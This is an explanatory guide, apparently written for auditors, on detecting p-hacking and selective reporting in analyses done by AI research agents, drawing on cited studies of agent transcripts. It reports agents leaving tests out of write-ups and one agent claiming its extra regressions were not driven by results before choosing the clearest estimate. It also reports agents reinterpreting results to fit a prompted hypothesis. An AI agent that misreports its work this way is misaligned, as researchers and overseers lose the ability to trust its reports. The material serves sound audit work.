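In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked academic psychologists in the United States about these practices and received anonymous answers from about 2,000 of them. To encourage honesty, the researchers promised some respondents a donation to a charity of their choice and said that more truthful answers would make it larger. The scoring method rewarded answers that were more common than respondents had predicted.

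Among those without the incentive, 63% admitted having at some point failed to report all of a study's outcome measures, and 38% admitted having decided whether to exclude data after looking at the effect on the results. With the incentive, the figures were 67% and 43%. Researchers seem fairly willing to admit these practices, perhaps because many consider them defensible.

But the survey asked whether a psychologist had ever done these things, so someone who omitted one unimportant measure twenty years ago gives the same answer as someone who does it in every paper. Only about a third of those invited replied, and the survey did not connect any admission to a published result. Its results suggest that an auditor should take the possibility of selective reporting seriously in any psychology paper, but they don't show which papers to distrust.

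Asking about a specific study seems to work much worse. Chan and colleagues asked the Danish trialists whether they had left any outcomes unreported. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, but the documents for all 42 trials showed unreported outcomes. They then sent the respondents a list of the missing outcomes, and none of the respondents added to it. Some may have forgotten, or may not have thought that minor measurements counted. Either way, an author's assurance that a paper is complete is weak evidence, much like an agent's assurance that it did not select on results.

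In 23 trials, authors explained why efficacy outcomes were missing, and in 7 of these they cited a lack of statistical significance. That is direct evidence of selective reporting, but it depends on authors volunteering their reasons.

### Judging the risk when information is missing

People who write systematic reviews have to decide how much to trust a trial even if they can't obtain its protocol or reach its authors. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, uses a tool called RoB 2 (for "risk of bias"). One of its five parts deals with selection of the reported result and has three questions:

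- Did the researchers follow an analysis plan that they finalised before they had access to unblinded outcome data?
- Is it likely that they selected this result from several eligible measurements of the outcome, such as different scales or time points, because of what the results were?
- Is it likely that they selected it from several eligible analyses of the data for the same reason?

A reviewer can answer "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". The result is at high risk of bias if the reviewer answers "yes" or "probably yes" to either question about selection. It is at low risk if the researchers followed a plan and the reviewer answers "no" or "probably no" to both questions. All other combinations lead to "some concerns".

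The "no information" option keeps reviewers from treating a missing plan as proof of p-hacking, or silence about other analyses as proof that there were none. But it also means that studies conducted very differently can get the same rating. Suppose one team tested a single outcome and another tested thirty, and neither published a plan or mentioned any other tests. A careful reviewer might answer "no information" to all three questions for both papers and rate both "some concerns".

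Language models can apply these rules inconsistently. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer the tool's questions and also rate each part directly. For the part on selective reporting, models' direct ratings matched the ratings implied by their own answers between 45% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. Even 99% agreement would not mean that the answers were correct, since a model can apply the rules perfectly to a misreading of the paper.

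### Reanalysing the data with agents

If the data are available, an auditor can run the analyses that the authors might have tried. A multiverse analysis estimates the same effect under every combination of a set of defensible choices. It used to take too much work to be routine, but agents have made it much cheaper. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) applied an agent-based version to ten papers from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 per paper.

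Their system divides the work among several agents. One agent reproduces the published estimate. A second lists alternative analysis choices, such as the sample, outcome and model. A third rejects the indefensible ones and decides how to calculate p-values, both before any agent has seen an alternative estimate. A fourth runs the combinations of the most important remaining choices, and another checks its code. Across the ten papers, this produced 1,755 specifications. The share with the published direction and p below 0.05 ranged from zero in two papers to 78% for one outcome in another. The direction of an effect usually held up better than its significance.

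Gao and Xiao also found patterns that selective reporting could explain. Five of the ten papers made a specific claim about robustness that their own data did not support. In one, the authors wrote that calculating standard errors at the level where treatment was assigned did not change their results, but every headline result lost significance when the agents did this. In another case, the published version of a paper did not include a null result from an earlier public version, and the result was still null when the agents reproduced the test.

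A third paper had a problem in its sample construction, which the agents could fix in several reasonable ways. The published sample gave p = 0.033, while the corrected samples gave values from 0.051 to 0.098. An author who tried several samples and kept the significant one would produce this pattern, but so would an author who used one sample and never thought about the others. The pattern disappeared under a more conventional method of calculating p-values, which gave values from 0.020 to 0.047 for the corrected samples.

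Gao and Xiao write that such patterns "do not establish selective reporting or author intent". Authors may have good reasons that they didn't write down, reviewers may have asked for changes, and journals limit space. The results also depend on the agents' judgement. When a model from another company repeated the whole procedure, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. For one of the others, the share of specifications supporting the published result was 46% instead of 10%, because the second model never suggested a control for differing trends that the first had included throughout.

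In the much larger companion study, *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) examined 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments. These are real events, such as a change in trading rules, that affect some firms and not others. They found the authors' data or code for only 20 papers, so agents rebuilt most of the datasets from databases that had often changed since publication. The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates that claimed an effect in a particular direction. A failure to reproduce an estimate may reflect different data or an agent's error, so it is weak evidence of p-hacking.

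The claims that did reproduce are more informative. Where the agents could identify the authors' own specification, it supported the published claim in 81% of cases. Support fell to an average of 64% when the agents changed one choice and 47% when they changed three or more. Selecting the most favourable specification would produce a decline like this, but so would choosing the best one for good reasons, since alternatives can add noise or measure something slightly different.

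The papers often did not help to decide between these explanations. For each paper, an agent identified the four to six choices that most threatened the claim, and the authors had not discussed 42% of these choices. They may have tried the alternatives and disliked the results, or never thought of them.

### The order of the choices

Suppose a human researcher had studied the imaginary employment program and published the agent's finding about psychological distress among parents. An auditor with the questionnaire and the data could test all eighteen outcomes and would find none significant in the full sample.

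The researcher might have predicted an effect on parents' distress from the start and run only that test. Or they might have tested all eighteen outcomes, added covariates to the most promising one, and tested parents' distress only after those nineteen tests gave disappointing results. The paper, questionnaire and data could be identical in both cases, and a multiverse analysis would give the same result, but the p-value would be valid only in the first case.

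A dated registration can show that the researcher made some choices before seeing the data, and an earlier draft can show that others came later. Neither shows which result the researcher saw just before adding a covariate or dropping a group of participants. Statistical checks on many papers, such as the p-curve, can suggest selection somewhere among them but cannot reconstruct the steps behind any one paper. An agent's transcript can record those steps and their results in order.

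## Comparing the tests run with the tests reported

An auditor checks for selective reporting by comparing the tests in the transcript with the results in the write-up. This takes judgement, because one line of code can run hundreds of tests, and agents repeat, break and revise their analyses as they work.

The full procedure is a proposal, and nobody appears to have published an error rate for it. Researchers have tried some of its steps separately, mostly using language models to do the reading.

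### Listing every test

The script that an agent saves at the end is of little use for finding out which tests it ran. Gunsilius and colleagues told their agents to save a program that reran only the chosen analysis, so it left out the other tests. They also reran an agent 3,000 times on real minimum-wage data, and in 97.9% of those reruns it ran an analysis before writing any script file. An auditor has to look for these early tests among the commands and outputs in the transcript.

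One way to find the tests an agent ran is to use a program that searches the executed code for calls to statistical functions, such as a t-test or a regression, and reads the variables and results. This works on any existing transcript, but a loop that tests seventeen outcomes contains only one call. The program then has to count the tests from the output, and the agent may have printed only the smallest p-value.

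The auditor can instead instrument the statistical library, which means modifying it to write a record to a file whenever it fits a model. A loop of seventeen regressions then leaves seventeen records, regardless of what the agent prints. Someone has to set this up before the run or rerun the recorded commands afterwards with the same data and software. Instrumentation can also record too much, since a bootstrap may fit one model a thousand times to calculate a single standard error. Both methods can miss a test that the agent programs by hand, such as by dividing a difference in means by its standard error. An auditor could use both methods and investigate any disagreement between them.

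Gunsilius and colleagues have come closest to doing this at scale. They used GPT-6-Luna to label each step in 2,944 of the minimum-wage reruns with one of eight purposes, such as inspecting data, estimating a model or writing the report. In another experiment, on immigration and support for the welfare state, they collected 811 estimated analyses from the logs of 60 runs, or about 13.5 per run. They give no error rate for either exercise. An auditor also cannot tell from a step's label how many tests the step contained.

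For each test, the auditor records the outcome, predictor, sample, covariates, p-value and time, along with the type of model and standard error. Recording the sample as the rows used is safest, because two filters that look different can select the same people. The time helps identify outdated results. In the minimum-wage reruns, about 23.5% of agents edited the script containing their final analysis after they had started writing the report, so some reported numbers could come from an earlier version.

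The auditor then merges repeated tests and sets aside attempts that crashed before returning a result. Suppose an agent analyses another of the simulated datasets for the imaginary employment program. Its code calls the regression function 27 times. Four calls crash because of a misspelled column name, and five repeat an earlier test while the agent reformats a table. That leaves 18 distinct tests, one for each of the nine outcomes at each follow-up date. Part of the list might look like this, with assignment to the program as the predictor, all 2,000 participants as the sample and site as the only covariate:

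| Time | Outcome | p-value | In the write-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Employment, 12 months | 0.64 | No |
| 10:06 | Debt in collections, 12 months | 0.012 | Yes |
| 10:06 | Food insecurity, 12 months | 0.09 | Yes |
| 10:06 | Financial security, 12 months | 0.21 | Yes |
| 10:06 | Self-rated health, 6 months | 0.47 | No |

### Matching the list with the write-up

The auditor also needs a list of claims from the write-up. The list includes estimates and p-values, results stated in words, such as "the program had no effect on employment", and statements about the search itself, such as "we examined all eighteen outcomes". It also includes any claim that the results were similar in other specifications, because the auditor can check whether the agent ran any.

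Comparing the two lists gives four possible results:

| Result | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Reported | The write-up gives the result of the test, in numbers or in words |
| Disclosed only as a count | The write-up includes the test in a total but does not give its result |
| Undisclosed | The write-up neither reports the test nor counts it |
| Reported but never run | The write-up gives a result that matches no test in the transcript |

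In the example, the agent writes that the program reduced financial hardship. It reports three tests, for debt, food insecurity and financial security, and leaves the other fifteen undisclosed. If the agent had added that it tested eighteen outcomes in total, those fifteen would be classified as disclosed only as a count. Readers still wouldn't know the missing results, but they could correct the reported p-values for the number of tests.

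Language models can find the stated number of tests in many write-ups. Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol read 831 reports on the minimum-wage data, and it found a stated number of tests in 823. The agents that wrote the reports had been instructed to keep a complete record of the analyses they attempted, so agents with other instructions may disclose less. An auditor should compare any stated count with the transcript, since the agent may have miscounted.

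A reported result with no matching test in the transcript could be an invention, a copying error, or the output of code that the agent ran outside the recorded session. The auditor should check for missing log entries before calling it a fabrication.

### Tests that are hard to count

Debugging can make it unclear how many results an agent had to choose from. Suppose an agent tests the program's effect on earnings and gets p = 0.30. It then notices that it treated the missing-value code 9999 as a dollar amount, fixes the mistake and gets p = 0.04. The first result was wrong, and the write-up doesn't need to include it. But the agent might not have looked for a mistake if the first p-value had been 0.04. The auditor can keep both entries, mark the first as superseded and leave it out of the count. If an agent repeatedly finds mistakes after disappointing results and never after significant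 ones, the auditor will then be able to see the pattern.

Diagnostic tests also produce p-values. An agent may test whether the treatment and control groups were similar at the start, or whether a regression's errors have constant variance. Neither tests whether the program works, so the auditor should record them but not count them among the agent's chances to find an effect. They still matter if the agent used them to choose a specification.

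Robustness checks are harder to count because they test the same hypothesis in a slightly different way. Adding age to a regression usually changes the p-value only a little, so counting the new regression as a completely separate test overstates how much the agent searched. Ignoring it would be worse, because an agent that gets p = 0.07 without age and p = 0.03 with it can call the second regression its main analysis and the first a robustness check, or leave the first out. The auditor should therefore disregard the agent's labels and give two totals, one for distinct hypotheses and one for all specifications.

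An agent can also search without running a formal test, by printing a table of group averages as in the earlier example run. The auditor can calculate the missing p-values from the same data and list them as informal comparisons. Plots are harder to audit because the transcript may contain only the command that drew the image and not show whether the agent looked at it.

Informal comparisons between groups could be common. In the minimum-wage reruns, 85% of the steps in the first tenth of a run were data inspection. That also includes reading the codebook and checking for missing values, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents made these comparisons.

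### Deciding whether two analyses are the same

An auditor can't match analyses by comparing lines of code. One agent may write a regression in Python and another in R, with different variable names and a different way of filtering the sample. Gunsilius and colleagues match by statistical content instead. They define an analysis as

q = (M, H₀)

where M is the statistical model, including the outcome, population and control variables, and H₀ is the exact null hypothesis, such as that the program has no effect on debt. Two analyses match if they have the same model and the same null hypothesis, even if the code has nothing in common.

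After finishing a run, the agent receives a commitment prompt and describes its completed analysis, without revising it, in five fields: model, null hypothesis, population, outcome and sample restrictions. It then receives a comparison prompt containing the description from another run and must judge whether the two analyses are the same, ignoring differences in notation and treating anything left ambiguous as a mismatch.

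For the minimum-wage data, Gunsilius and colleagues had a separate reviewer, GPT-6.1-Sol, make the final decision because they did not want to rely on the weaker GPT-6-Luna to compare complicated analyses. The reviewer received the descriptions in batches of 60 and could mark a pair as unresolved. It did so for only 15 of 3,000 reruns, but this low rate does not establish that its other decisions were right.

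Restaurants that closed between the two surveys caused one of the difficulties. Some agents kept every restaurant with complete employment figures. Others kept restaurants that were open or permanently closed and set employment at the closed ones to zero. The data already contained those zeros, so both rules selected the same 391 restaurants with the same values, and the reviewer had to treat them as identical. Keeping only restaurants that answered the second survey gave a different sample of 385.

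Gunsilius and colleagues designed this method to compare the final analyses of separate runs. To audit a single run, an auditor would need to describe every executed test in the same five fields, describe every claim in the write-up, and ask a model to match the tests to the claims. This adaptation is only a proposal, and it requires two changes.

The auditor must also record how the agent calculated the p-value. Gunsilius and colleagues ignore standard errors when they match analyses, and assume that an agent doesn't choose among ways of calculating a p-value once it has chosen a model and hypothesis. An agent that tries three kinds of standard error and reports the smallest p-value has p-hacked, but they would count only one analysis.

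The other change is to base the descriptions on the executed code. The method assumes that the code correctly carries out the analysis, that the agent accurately describes the model and hypothesis it used, and that it correctly judges whether two descriptions match. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "Trust your agent", and in their comparison prompt they even tell the agent to trust the descriptions and not to infer a different model from the code. That is reasonable for someone who has already decided to rely on the agent's work, but an auditor is trying to find out whether the agent's account is true.

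The assumption covers which tests the agent ran but not why it reported a particular result. In the immigration experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna to prepare a brief for a policy roundtable and lead with the most compelling finding. The agent ran the same regression on six measures of support for the welfare state. It wrote in its log that the additional regressions were a check on breadth and not driven by results, then chose the measure with "the clearest negative estimate".

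### Correcting the p-value for the missing tests

The smallest of the 18 p-values in the employment example is 0.012. A reader of the write-up knows about three tests and can correct for them with the Šidák formula. This is the earlier calculation of the chance of at least one false positive in k independent tests, with the observed p-value in place of 0.05:

adjusted p = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Adjusting the p-value of 0.012 for three tests gives 1 − 0.988³ = 0.036, which is still significant at the 5% level. Adjusting it for all eighteen gives 1 − 0.988¹⁸ = 0.195. If the program has no effect, an analyst who runs eighteen independent tests will find at least one p-value of 0.012 or lower about one time in five.

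The finding's adjusted p-value is 0.047 for four tests and 0.059 for five, so leaving out two tests is enough to make it look significant after correction when it is not. An auditor can therefore show that the reported result is unreliable without an exact count of the tests. The exact count matters more for very small p-values.

An auditor can apply the Bonferroni correction to the p-value instead of the threshold by multiplying the p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1. The corrected p-value is 0.036 for three tests and 0.216 for eighteen. These results are slightly higher than Šidák's because Bonferroni adds the chances of several events, and the chance that at least one of them happens can't exceed that sum. This limit holds however the tests are related, whereas the Šidák calculation is exact only for independent tests.

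Both corrections can be too severe when tests are strongly correlated. Someone in debt at 6 months is likely to be in debt at 12 months, so the second test gives the agent less than a full extra chance of a false positive. The Westfall–Young method, named after the statisticians Peter Westfall and Stanley Young, measures the effect of these correlations by permutation:

1. Shuffle which participants are labelled as assigned to the program, within each site, and leave their outcomes unchanged.
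2. Run all eighteen tests on the shuffled data and save the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Calculate how often the smallest p-value was 0.012 or lower. This share is the adjusted p-value.

Shuffling preserves the correlations among outcomes, as it does in the planted-null datasets made by permutation. If all eighteen tests always agreed, the adjusted p-value would be about 0.012, as for a single test. If they were independent, it would be about 0.195. If the 6-month and 12-month tests for each outcome always agreed but the nine outcomes were independent, there would in effect be nine tests, and the adjusted p-value would be about 0.103.

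A transcript is especially useful for this method because the auditor needs code for every test, including those missing from the write-up. Simple shuffling is justified here because the program was assigned at random. Without random assignment, shuffling the predictor would also break its relationship with the covariates, so the auditor would need another way to generate data with no effect.

### Why agents' own corrections fail

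Agents often correct for multiple testing without being asked, but they usually leave the corrected value out of their headline findings. Gunsilius and colleagues argue that the corrections would be unreliable even if agents reported them prominently, because the agents choose the list of tests based on the data.

A Bonferroni correction is valid if someone fixes the list of tests in advance and includes every analysis the agent might report. If an agent stops at a promising third test and corrects for three tests, Gelman's objection to counting applies, because the agent might have continued to thirty with different data.

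The minimum-wage study shows how much the list can vary. It used the economists David Card and Alan Krueger's survey of 410 fast-food restaurants, conducted before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992. GPT-6.1-Sol reported a finding with p = 0.027 and counted 26 specifications. It then applied a Holm correction, which treats the smallest p-value as Bonferroni does, and obtained an adjusted p-value of 0.70.

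When Gunsilius and colleagues gave the same agent random samples of 150 restaurants, it counted between 6 and 194 tests. In 200 further runs, they kept all the restaurants but shuffled which state each belonged to. The counts ranged from 12 to 1,252, though half were between 24 and 36. The variation hardly matters for this finding, because correcting for even 6 tests would raise its p-value to 0.16. But a finding with p = 0.001 would be significant after correction for 26 tests and not for 194.

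The agent's list was also incomplete. Between 25% and 36% of the reruns ended with an analysis that was not among the original 26. Across all the reruns, the agent reported 129 distinct analyses, and a Bonferroni correction for 38 or more would raise a p-value of 0.027 to 1. The agent's correction was therefore enough to make the finding nonsignificant, but it did not cover every analysis the agent might have reported.

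Inconsistent correction for multiple testing can also lead to different conclusions from similar evidence. Gunsilius and colleagues looked at 49 simulated datasets in which the employment program had a moderate real effect and GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis. In 40 runs, the agent corrected for 18 tests, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.0028. In the other nine, it made no correction. In three of those nine, it kept a finding with a p-value between roughly 0.003 and 0.02, but it rejected findings in the same range when it applied the correction.

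The agent kept 30 of the 49 real effects. Gunsilius and colleagues then compared each p-value with those from 51 runs in which the agent had reported the same analysis on data without an effect. This method kept 39 of the real effects, including all 30 that the agent had kept. Correcting for a count of tests can therefore miss real effects, because it doesn't account for how strongly the agent's choice depended on the results.

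An auditor's count from the transcript has a similar limitation. The codebook for the employment program fixed the eighteen outcomes in advance, so correcting for eighteen tests is valid if the agent would never have run anything beyond those regressions. If it might have added covariates or tried subgroups, eighteen is only the number of tests it had run when it stopped. A reader can then use the adjusted value of 0.195 to see how much the unreported tests matter, but it isn't a valid p-value for the agent's whole search. Estimating that p-value requires rerunning the agent on other data.

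### Systems that link claims to code

Developers can automate part of this audit by building it into the agent's software. An early example is data-to-paper, which Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony described in *Autonomous LLM-Driven Research* (2024). It takes language models through 17 steps, from exploring a dataset to assembling a paper, with a hypothesis-testing plan made before the main analysis. The platform runs the code itself and tracks the resulting numbers, so a reader can trace a result in the paper back to the code and data that produced it. Its log files also let someone replay the run and generate the same manuscript.

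These links make it easy to identify a reported result whose test was never run. They do not lead a reader to undisclosed tests, because they start from claims in the paper. To find those tests, an auditor would have to search the log files for tests with no link to the paper.

Ifargan and colleagues tested the accuracy of the papers rather than their completeness. For simple datasets and research goals, about 80% to 90% of the papers the system wrote on its own reproduced published findings without major errors. The system also produced different analyses and manuscripts each time it ran on the same data. A user could run it ten times and submit the most impressive paper, and every number in that paper would still link correctly to its code.

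OmniScientist, a more recent system for writing papers from raw data, also counts tests. Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) applied it to 36 datasets from fields including seismology, medicine and ecology. They prompt the agent to count every statistical test it ran and correct for that number. A program then checks the agent's results before it can finish the experiment. The program rejects numbers that do not appear in the output of executed code, and it requires the agent to state how many tests it ran if it reports two or more p-values.

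But the prompt also tells the agent to put failed or weak analyses in a category called "demoted", and adds that "the paper does not mention it, it only lives in the trace". This applies even to the test of the original hypothesis if it fails. The program enforces the rule by rejecting any non-significant analysis the agent tries to keep in the paper, unless it is the main finding. The multiple-testing correction must count the demoted analyses, so the agent can't make a p-value look better by demoting failures.

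Over the 36 runs, the agent included 265 analyses in its papers and demoted 67, about a fifth of the total. The program rejected the agent's results 51 times, in 26 of the runs, because it had left a non-significant analysis in the paper. Li and colleagues interpret these rejections as attempts to present weak results as findings. Some may have been, but the program would also reject results from an agent that honestly reported a failed robustness check.

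The system therefore corrects for selection while requiring selective reporting. Readers learn of the demoted analyses only as part of a count, and only if the paper states the total number of tests. Li and colleagues do not report how many papers did. The papers included some unfavourable results. The agent judged its own hypothesis to be only partly supported in 17 runs and refuted in two. In the seismology study, it reported that its prediction about types of instrument had failed, although it made a different result the headline.

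The program rejected the agent's results only once for a missing or understated test count, but this is weak evidence that the agent counted honestly. In the conditions that Li and colleagues list, the program checks that the count covers the demoted analyses, which the agent listed itself. It does not extract the tests from the executed code and compare the totals. The agent executed code about 32 times per run during the experiment stage and listed about nine analyses. This difference doesn't show that the agent undercounted, because many of the executions were probably debugging or data preparation, and some may have contained several tests. An auditor could check the count by extracting the tests from the traces, which the system already stores.

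## Recognising covariate fishing, subgroup mining and post hoc exclusions

An auditor who has listed an agent's tests knows which results the write-up omits, and the order of the tests can suggest why the analysis changed. Three kinds of change deserve particular attention: adding or dropping control variables, switching to a subgroup, and removing or recoding data. All three have legitimate uses, and an honest agent can leave nearly the same transcript as one searching for significance.

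### Covariate fishing

A covariate, or control variable, is one that an analyst adds to a regression to account for other influences on the outcome. Covariate fishing means trying different sets of covariates and keeping a set that makes the result significant. Each optional covariate can be included or left out, so five of them give 2⁵ = 32 possible models.

If the 32 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 81%. The real figure is much lower because the models share the same participants and outcome. In a randomised trial with one covariate, the regression estimate of the treatment effect is

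adjusted effect = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − b(Z̄₁ − Z̄₀)

Here Ȳ₁ and Ȳ₀ are the average outcomes in the treatment and control groups, Z̄₁ and Z̄₀ are the corresponding covariate averages, and b is the slope of the outcome on the covariate within the groups. Suppose treated participants score 0.8 points lower than controls on a distress scale and happen to be a year older on average, and distress rises by 0.3 points per year of age. Adjusting for age changes the estimate from −0.8 to −1.1. An analyst with several covariates can keep those whose chance imbalances push the estimate in the desired direction.

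The formula also implies that a covariate unrelated to the outcome changes very little, since b is then close to zero. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated an analyst who compared two groups without covariates, then added each covariate separately, and finally added them one after another. The number of covariates strongly affected the false-positive rate only if they were correlated with the outcome. Even then, the tests with and without a covariate are very similar. In a large randomised trial, adding a covariate correlated at 0.3 with the outcome gives a test statistic correlated at about 0.95 with the original one.

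Simmons and colleagues simulated an analyst who ran a plain t-test, then controlled for gender, then added an interaction between gender and the treatment. At least one result was significant 11.7% of the time. They counted a significant interaction as a success, and gender was unrelated to the outcome in their simulated data, so most of the increase probably came from the interaction rather than the covariate adjustment.

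Analysts of large observational databases have many covariates to choose from. *Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (2026) describes an analyst who starts with a conventional regression and then searches for an extra variable that makes chosen coefficients significant. The same search can produce significant F-tests, which check whether a group of coefficients could all be zero. A significant F-test is therefore poor evidence that the extra variable belongs in the model.

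Covariate fishing typically appears in a transcript as a non-significant estimate, a change to the list of covariates, and a significant estimate that the agent then reports. A script may also loop over combinations of covariates and sort the models by p-value. Adding a covariate and dropping it again after the p-value rises is especially suspicious, because any substantive reason for adding it, such as age affecting distress, still applies. In a survey of criminologists that Stefan and Schönbrodt cite, 32% admitted dropping covariates selectively based on p-values.

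An innocent agent may also start with a simple model and then add covariates. Analysts of randomised trials often do this to make estimates more precise, and the agent might have done it whatever the first result was. This explanation would be more credible if the agent had listed the covariates before running the first estimate.

### Subgroup mining

Subgroup mining means testing an effect in many parts of the sample and presenting one significant result as the finding. If ten subgroups do not overlap and the treatment has no effect in any of them, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%, the same as for any ten independent tests. Dividing participants by four sites, two sexes and whether they have children gives 16 subgroups, which raises the chance to 56%.

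Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated an analyst who tested the full sample and then both halves of one random grouping, such as men and women. The false-positive rate was just over 10%, and larger samples did not lower it. It rose quickly with more groupings. Testing only the two halves would give a rate of 9.75%, because they contain different people and the tests are therefore independent. The full-sample test adds slightly to this because it can be significant when neither of the other tests is. For example, two equal halves with p-values of 0.13, and effects in the same direction, give a full-sample p-value of about 0.03.

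Forking paths can also lead an analyst to a subgroup even when the analyst runs only one formal test. Gunsilius and colleagues give the example of an agent that studies the minimum wage and focuses on teenagers because their employment appears to have responded more than adults' did.

An auditor should look for a loop over groups, or a table of averages by group, followed by an explanation that applies to only one group. The explanation often first appears in the transcript after the result. The auditor should also check whether the agent tested the difference between groups. Suppose a program reduces distress by 1.2 points among parents (p = 0.02) and by 0.4 points among other participants (p = 0.42), with a standard error of 0.5 in both groups. The difference of 0.8 points has a standard error of 0.71 and a p-value of 0.26, so the data provide little evidence that the program works differently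 for parents, even though only their result is statistically significant.

An agent can also have a legitimate reason to loop over groups. The user may have asked which participants benefit most, or the codebook may name subgroups that the researchers planned to study. The agent may also be checking whether one site accounts for an overall effect. In each case, an honest write-up would include the number of groups the agent examined and the results for all of them.

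### Post hoc exclusions and recoding

An agent makes a post hoc exclusion when it removes observations after seeing a result. It might drop outliers, cut off the first months of a study or exclude participants who answered too quickly. Recoding keeps the observations but changes their values, for example by taking logarithms or dividing people into "young" and "old".

Covariates, subgroups and exclusions give an analyst a lot of freedom because researchers have no single standard for choosing them. Simmons and colleagues looked at about 30 psychology articles and found that researchers had excluded reaction times for being faster than 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, or for being among the fastest 2.5%. Any of these rules might be reasonable, but an analyst who tries several can keep the one that removes the largest number of inconvenient observations.

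Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated exclusions, which Simmons and colleagues did not. In a regression, they applied up to twelve methods of detecting outliers, and with each method they removed outliers in the predictor, the outcome or both. The false-positive rate reached almost 30% when the analyst tried all twelve. Stefan and Schönbrodt also cite a simulation by Bakker and Wicherts in which analysts chose a cut-off of 2, 2.5 or 3 standard deviations by whether it gave a significant result. With skewed data, the false-positive rate reached 45%.

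Language models have made another kind of recoding easy. Researchers now use them to label text, for example by political position, and then analyse the labels. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and several versions of each prompt. For 94.4% of hypotheses without a true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. Baumann and colleagues distinguish this from p-hacking because it changes the data rather than the analysis. For an auditor, however, an agent relabelling its texts after a disappointing regression is much the same as an agent changing an outlier rule.

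A new filter, date limit or coding rule is a warning sign if it first appears after the agent has printed an estimate. But the change may correct a real error, such as the missing-value code in the earlier earnings example.

The simulations give a rough idea of how much each practice can inflate a nominal 5% false-positive rate:

| Practice | What the simulated analyst could try | False-positive rate | Source |
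|---|---|---|---|
| Covariates | No control, gender, or gender and its interaction with treatment | 11.7% | Simmons and colleagues |
| Subgroups | The full sample and both halves of one grouping | Just over 10% | Stefan and Schönbrodt |
| Outliers | Twelve detection methods | Almost 30% | Stefan and Schönbrodt |
| Transformations | Logarithm, reciprocal and square root | More than 25% | Stefan and Schönbrodt |
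| Splitting a continuous variable | The original variable and three ways of grouping it | About 10% | Stefan and Schönbrodt |

A practice can add less to the false-positive rate when an analyst combines it with others. Stefan and Schönbrodt found that trying several outlier rules raised the rate from 5% to 15% on its own, but added only 3.5 percentage points after several other kinds of p-hacking. They also assumed that researchers would not automate the search with scripts. Agents routinely write loops, so their false-positive rates could be higher than these.

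### A four-part test

An auditor can screen for all three practices by flagging any change that meets four conditions:

1. The agent saw a result.
2. It then changed the covariates, the sample or the coding of the data.
3. The p-value fell.
4. The write-up does not disclose the earlier result.

"Saw" should cover both informal results, such as group averages, and choices the agent delegates to code. If a script fits 32 models and prints only the one with the smallest p-value, it has selected that model by its result, even though the agent never sees the others.

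A lower p-value after one change is weak evidence of p-hacking, because even an arbitrary change will lower it about half the time. A longer sequence can be more informative. If the order of k specifications had nothing to do with their results, and each was equally likely to give the smallest p-value, the last one would do so with probability 1/k, which is 20% for five specifications and 5% for twenty.

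Disclosure has to include the earlier result, so writing "we controlled for age" is not enough.

If the prompt favours a particular conclusion, the auditor should also flag changes that move the result towards it, even if the p-value rises. For example, a higher p-value for a negative effect would have fitted the belief assigned to the pro-immigration agents that Miao and colleagues studied.

The test will miss an agent that changes only its conclusion. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told agents to look among defensible approaches for the result that best matched a hypothesis. One of the two agents then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20 with a neutral prompt. Its regression results were much the same under both prompts, and nearly all of the change came from how it interpreted them. In one run, it counted an estimate with p = 0.10 as support,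 describing it as the largest negative one.

### Restoring the earlier choice

A flagged change may have had no real influence on the finding. To check, the auditor can rerun the final analysis with only that change reversed, for example by removing a covariate the agent added after a non-significant result or putting back participants it excluded. If the agent made several changes, the auditor reverses each one separately and then all of them together.

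The earlier p-value in the transcript is not enough to show how a covariate affects the final result, because the agent may have changed other things since. Suppose it added income as a covariate and later switched to a subgroup. The original result, without income, came from the full sample, so it doesn't show whether adjusting for income changes the result in the subgroup.

Simmons and colleagues proposed a similar rule for human authors in 2011. Anyone who excludes observations should also report the result with those observations included, and anyone who uses a covariate should also report the result without it. They accept that a correct analysis may require exclusions, but they wanted readers to see when a finding depends on one.

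The check is quick because the auditor reruns only the statistical code. Gunsilius and colleagues found that choosing an analysis could take an agent up to 157,000 times as long as running the chosen code.

The auditor should compare the estimates and standard errors as well as the p-values. A change from p = 0.049 to p = 0.055 means very little, even though it crosses the 0.05 threshold. A p-value can also fall because the standard error shrinks, even if the estimate barely moves. In the immigration experiment, the gap in estimates between agents with opposing beliefs was smaller than the gap among human teams, but the gap in their test statistics was almost nine times as large, so the agents' standard errors must generally have been much smaller.

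If the result disappears when the auditor restores the earlier choice, the finding depends on a decision that the agent made after seeing results. The decision could still be right, since restoring an obvious data error would also change the result. A stable result does not rule out p-hacking either, because the agent may have selected the outcome from many others.

### Comparing revisions after good and bad results

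An auditor cannot tell from one run whether the agent would have made the same change after a significant result. With many runs, the auditor can compare how often the agent revises its analysis after significant and non-significant first results. Let r_N be the share of non-significant first results that lead to a revision, and r_S the corresponding share for significant first results.

Suppose the null hypothesis is true, the agent revises at most once, and it reports whichever result came last. Suppose also that the second test is independent of the first. The agent can report a false positive by keeping a significant first result, with probability 0.05 × (1 − r_S), or by revising and getting a significant second result, with probability 0.05 × (0.05r_S + 0.95r_N). Adding these gives

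false-positive rate = 0.05 × [1 + 0.95 × (r_N − r_S)]

The false-positive rate therefore depends only on the difference between r_N and r_S. It is 5% for an agent that always revises and for one that never does. If the agent revises after every non-significant result and never after a significant one, the rate is 9.75%. More rounds of revision would raise this rate, while correlation between the tests would lower it.

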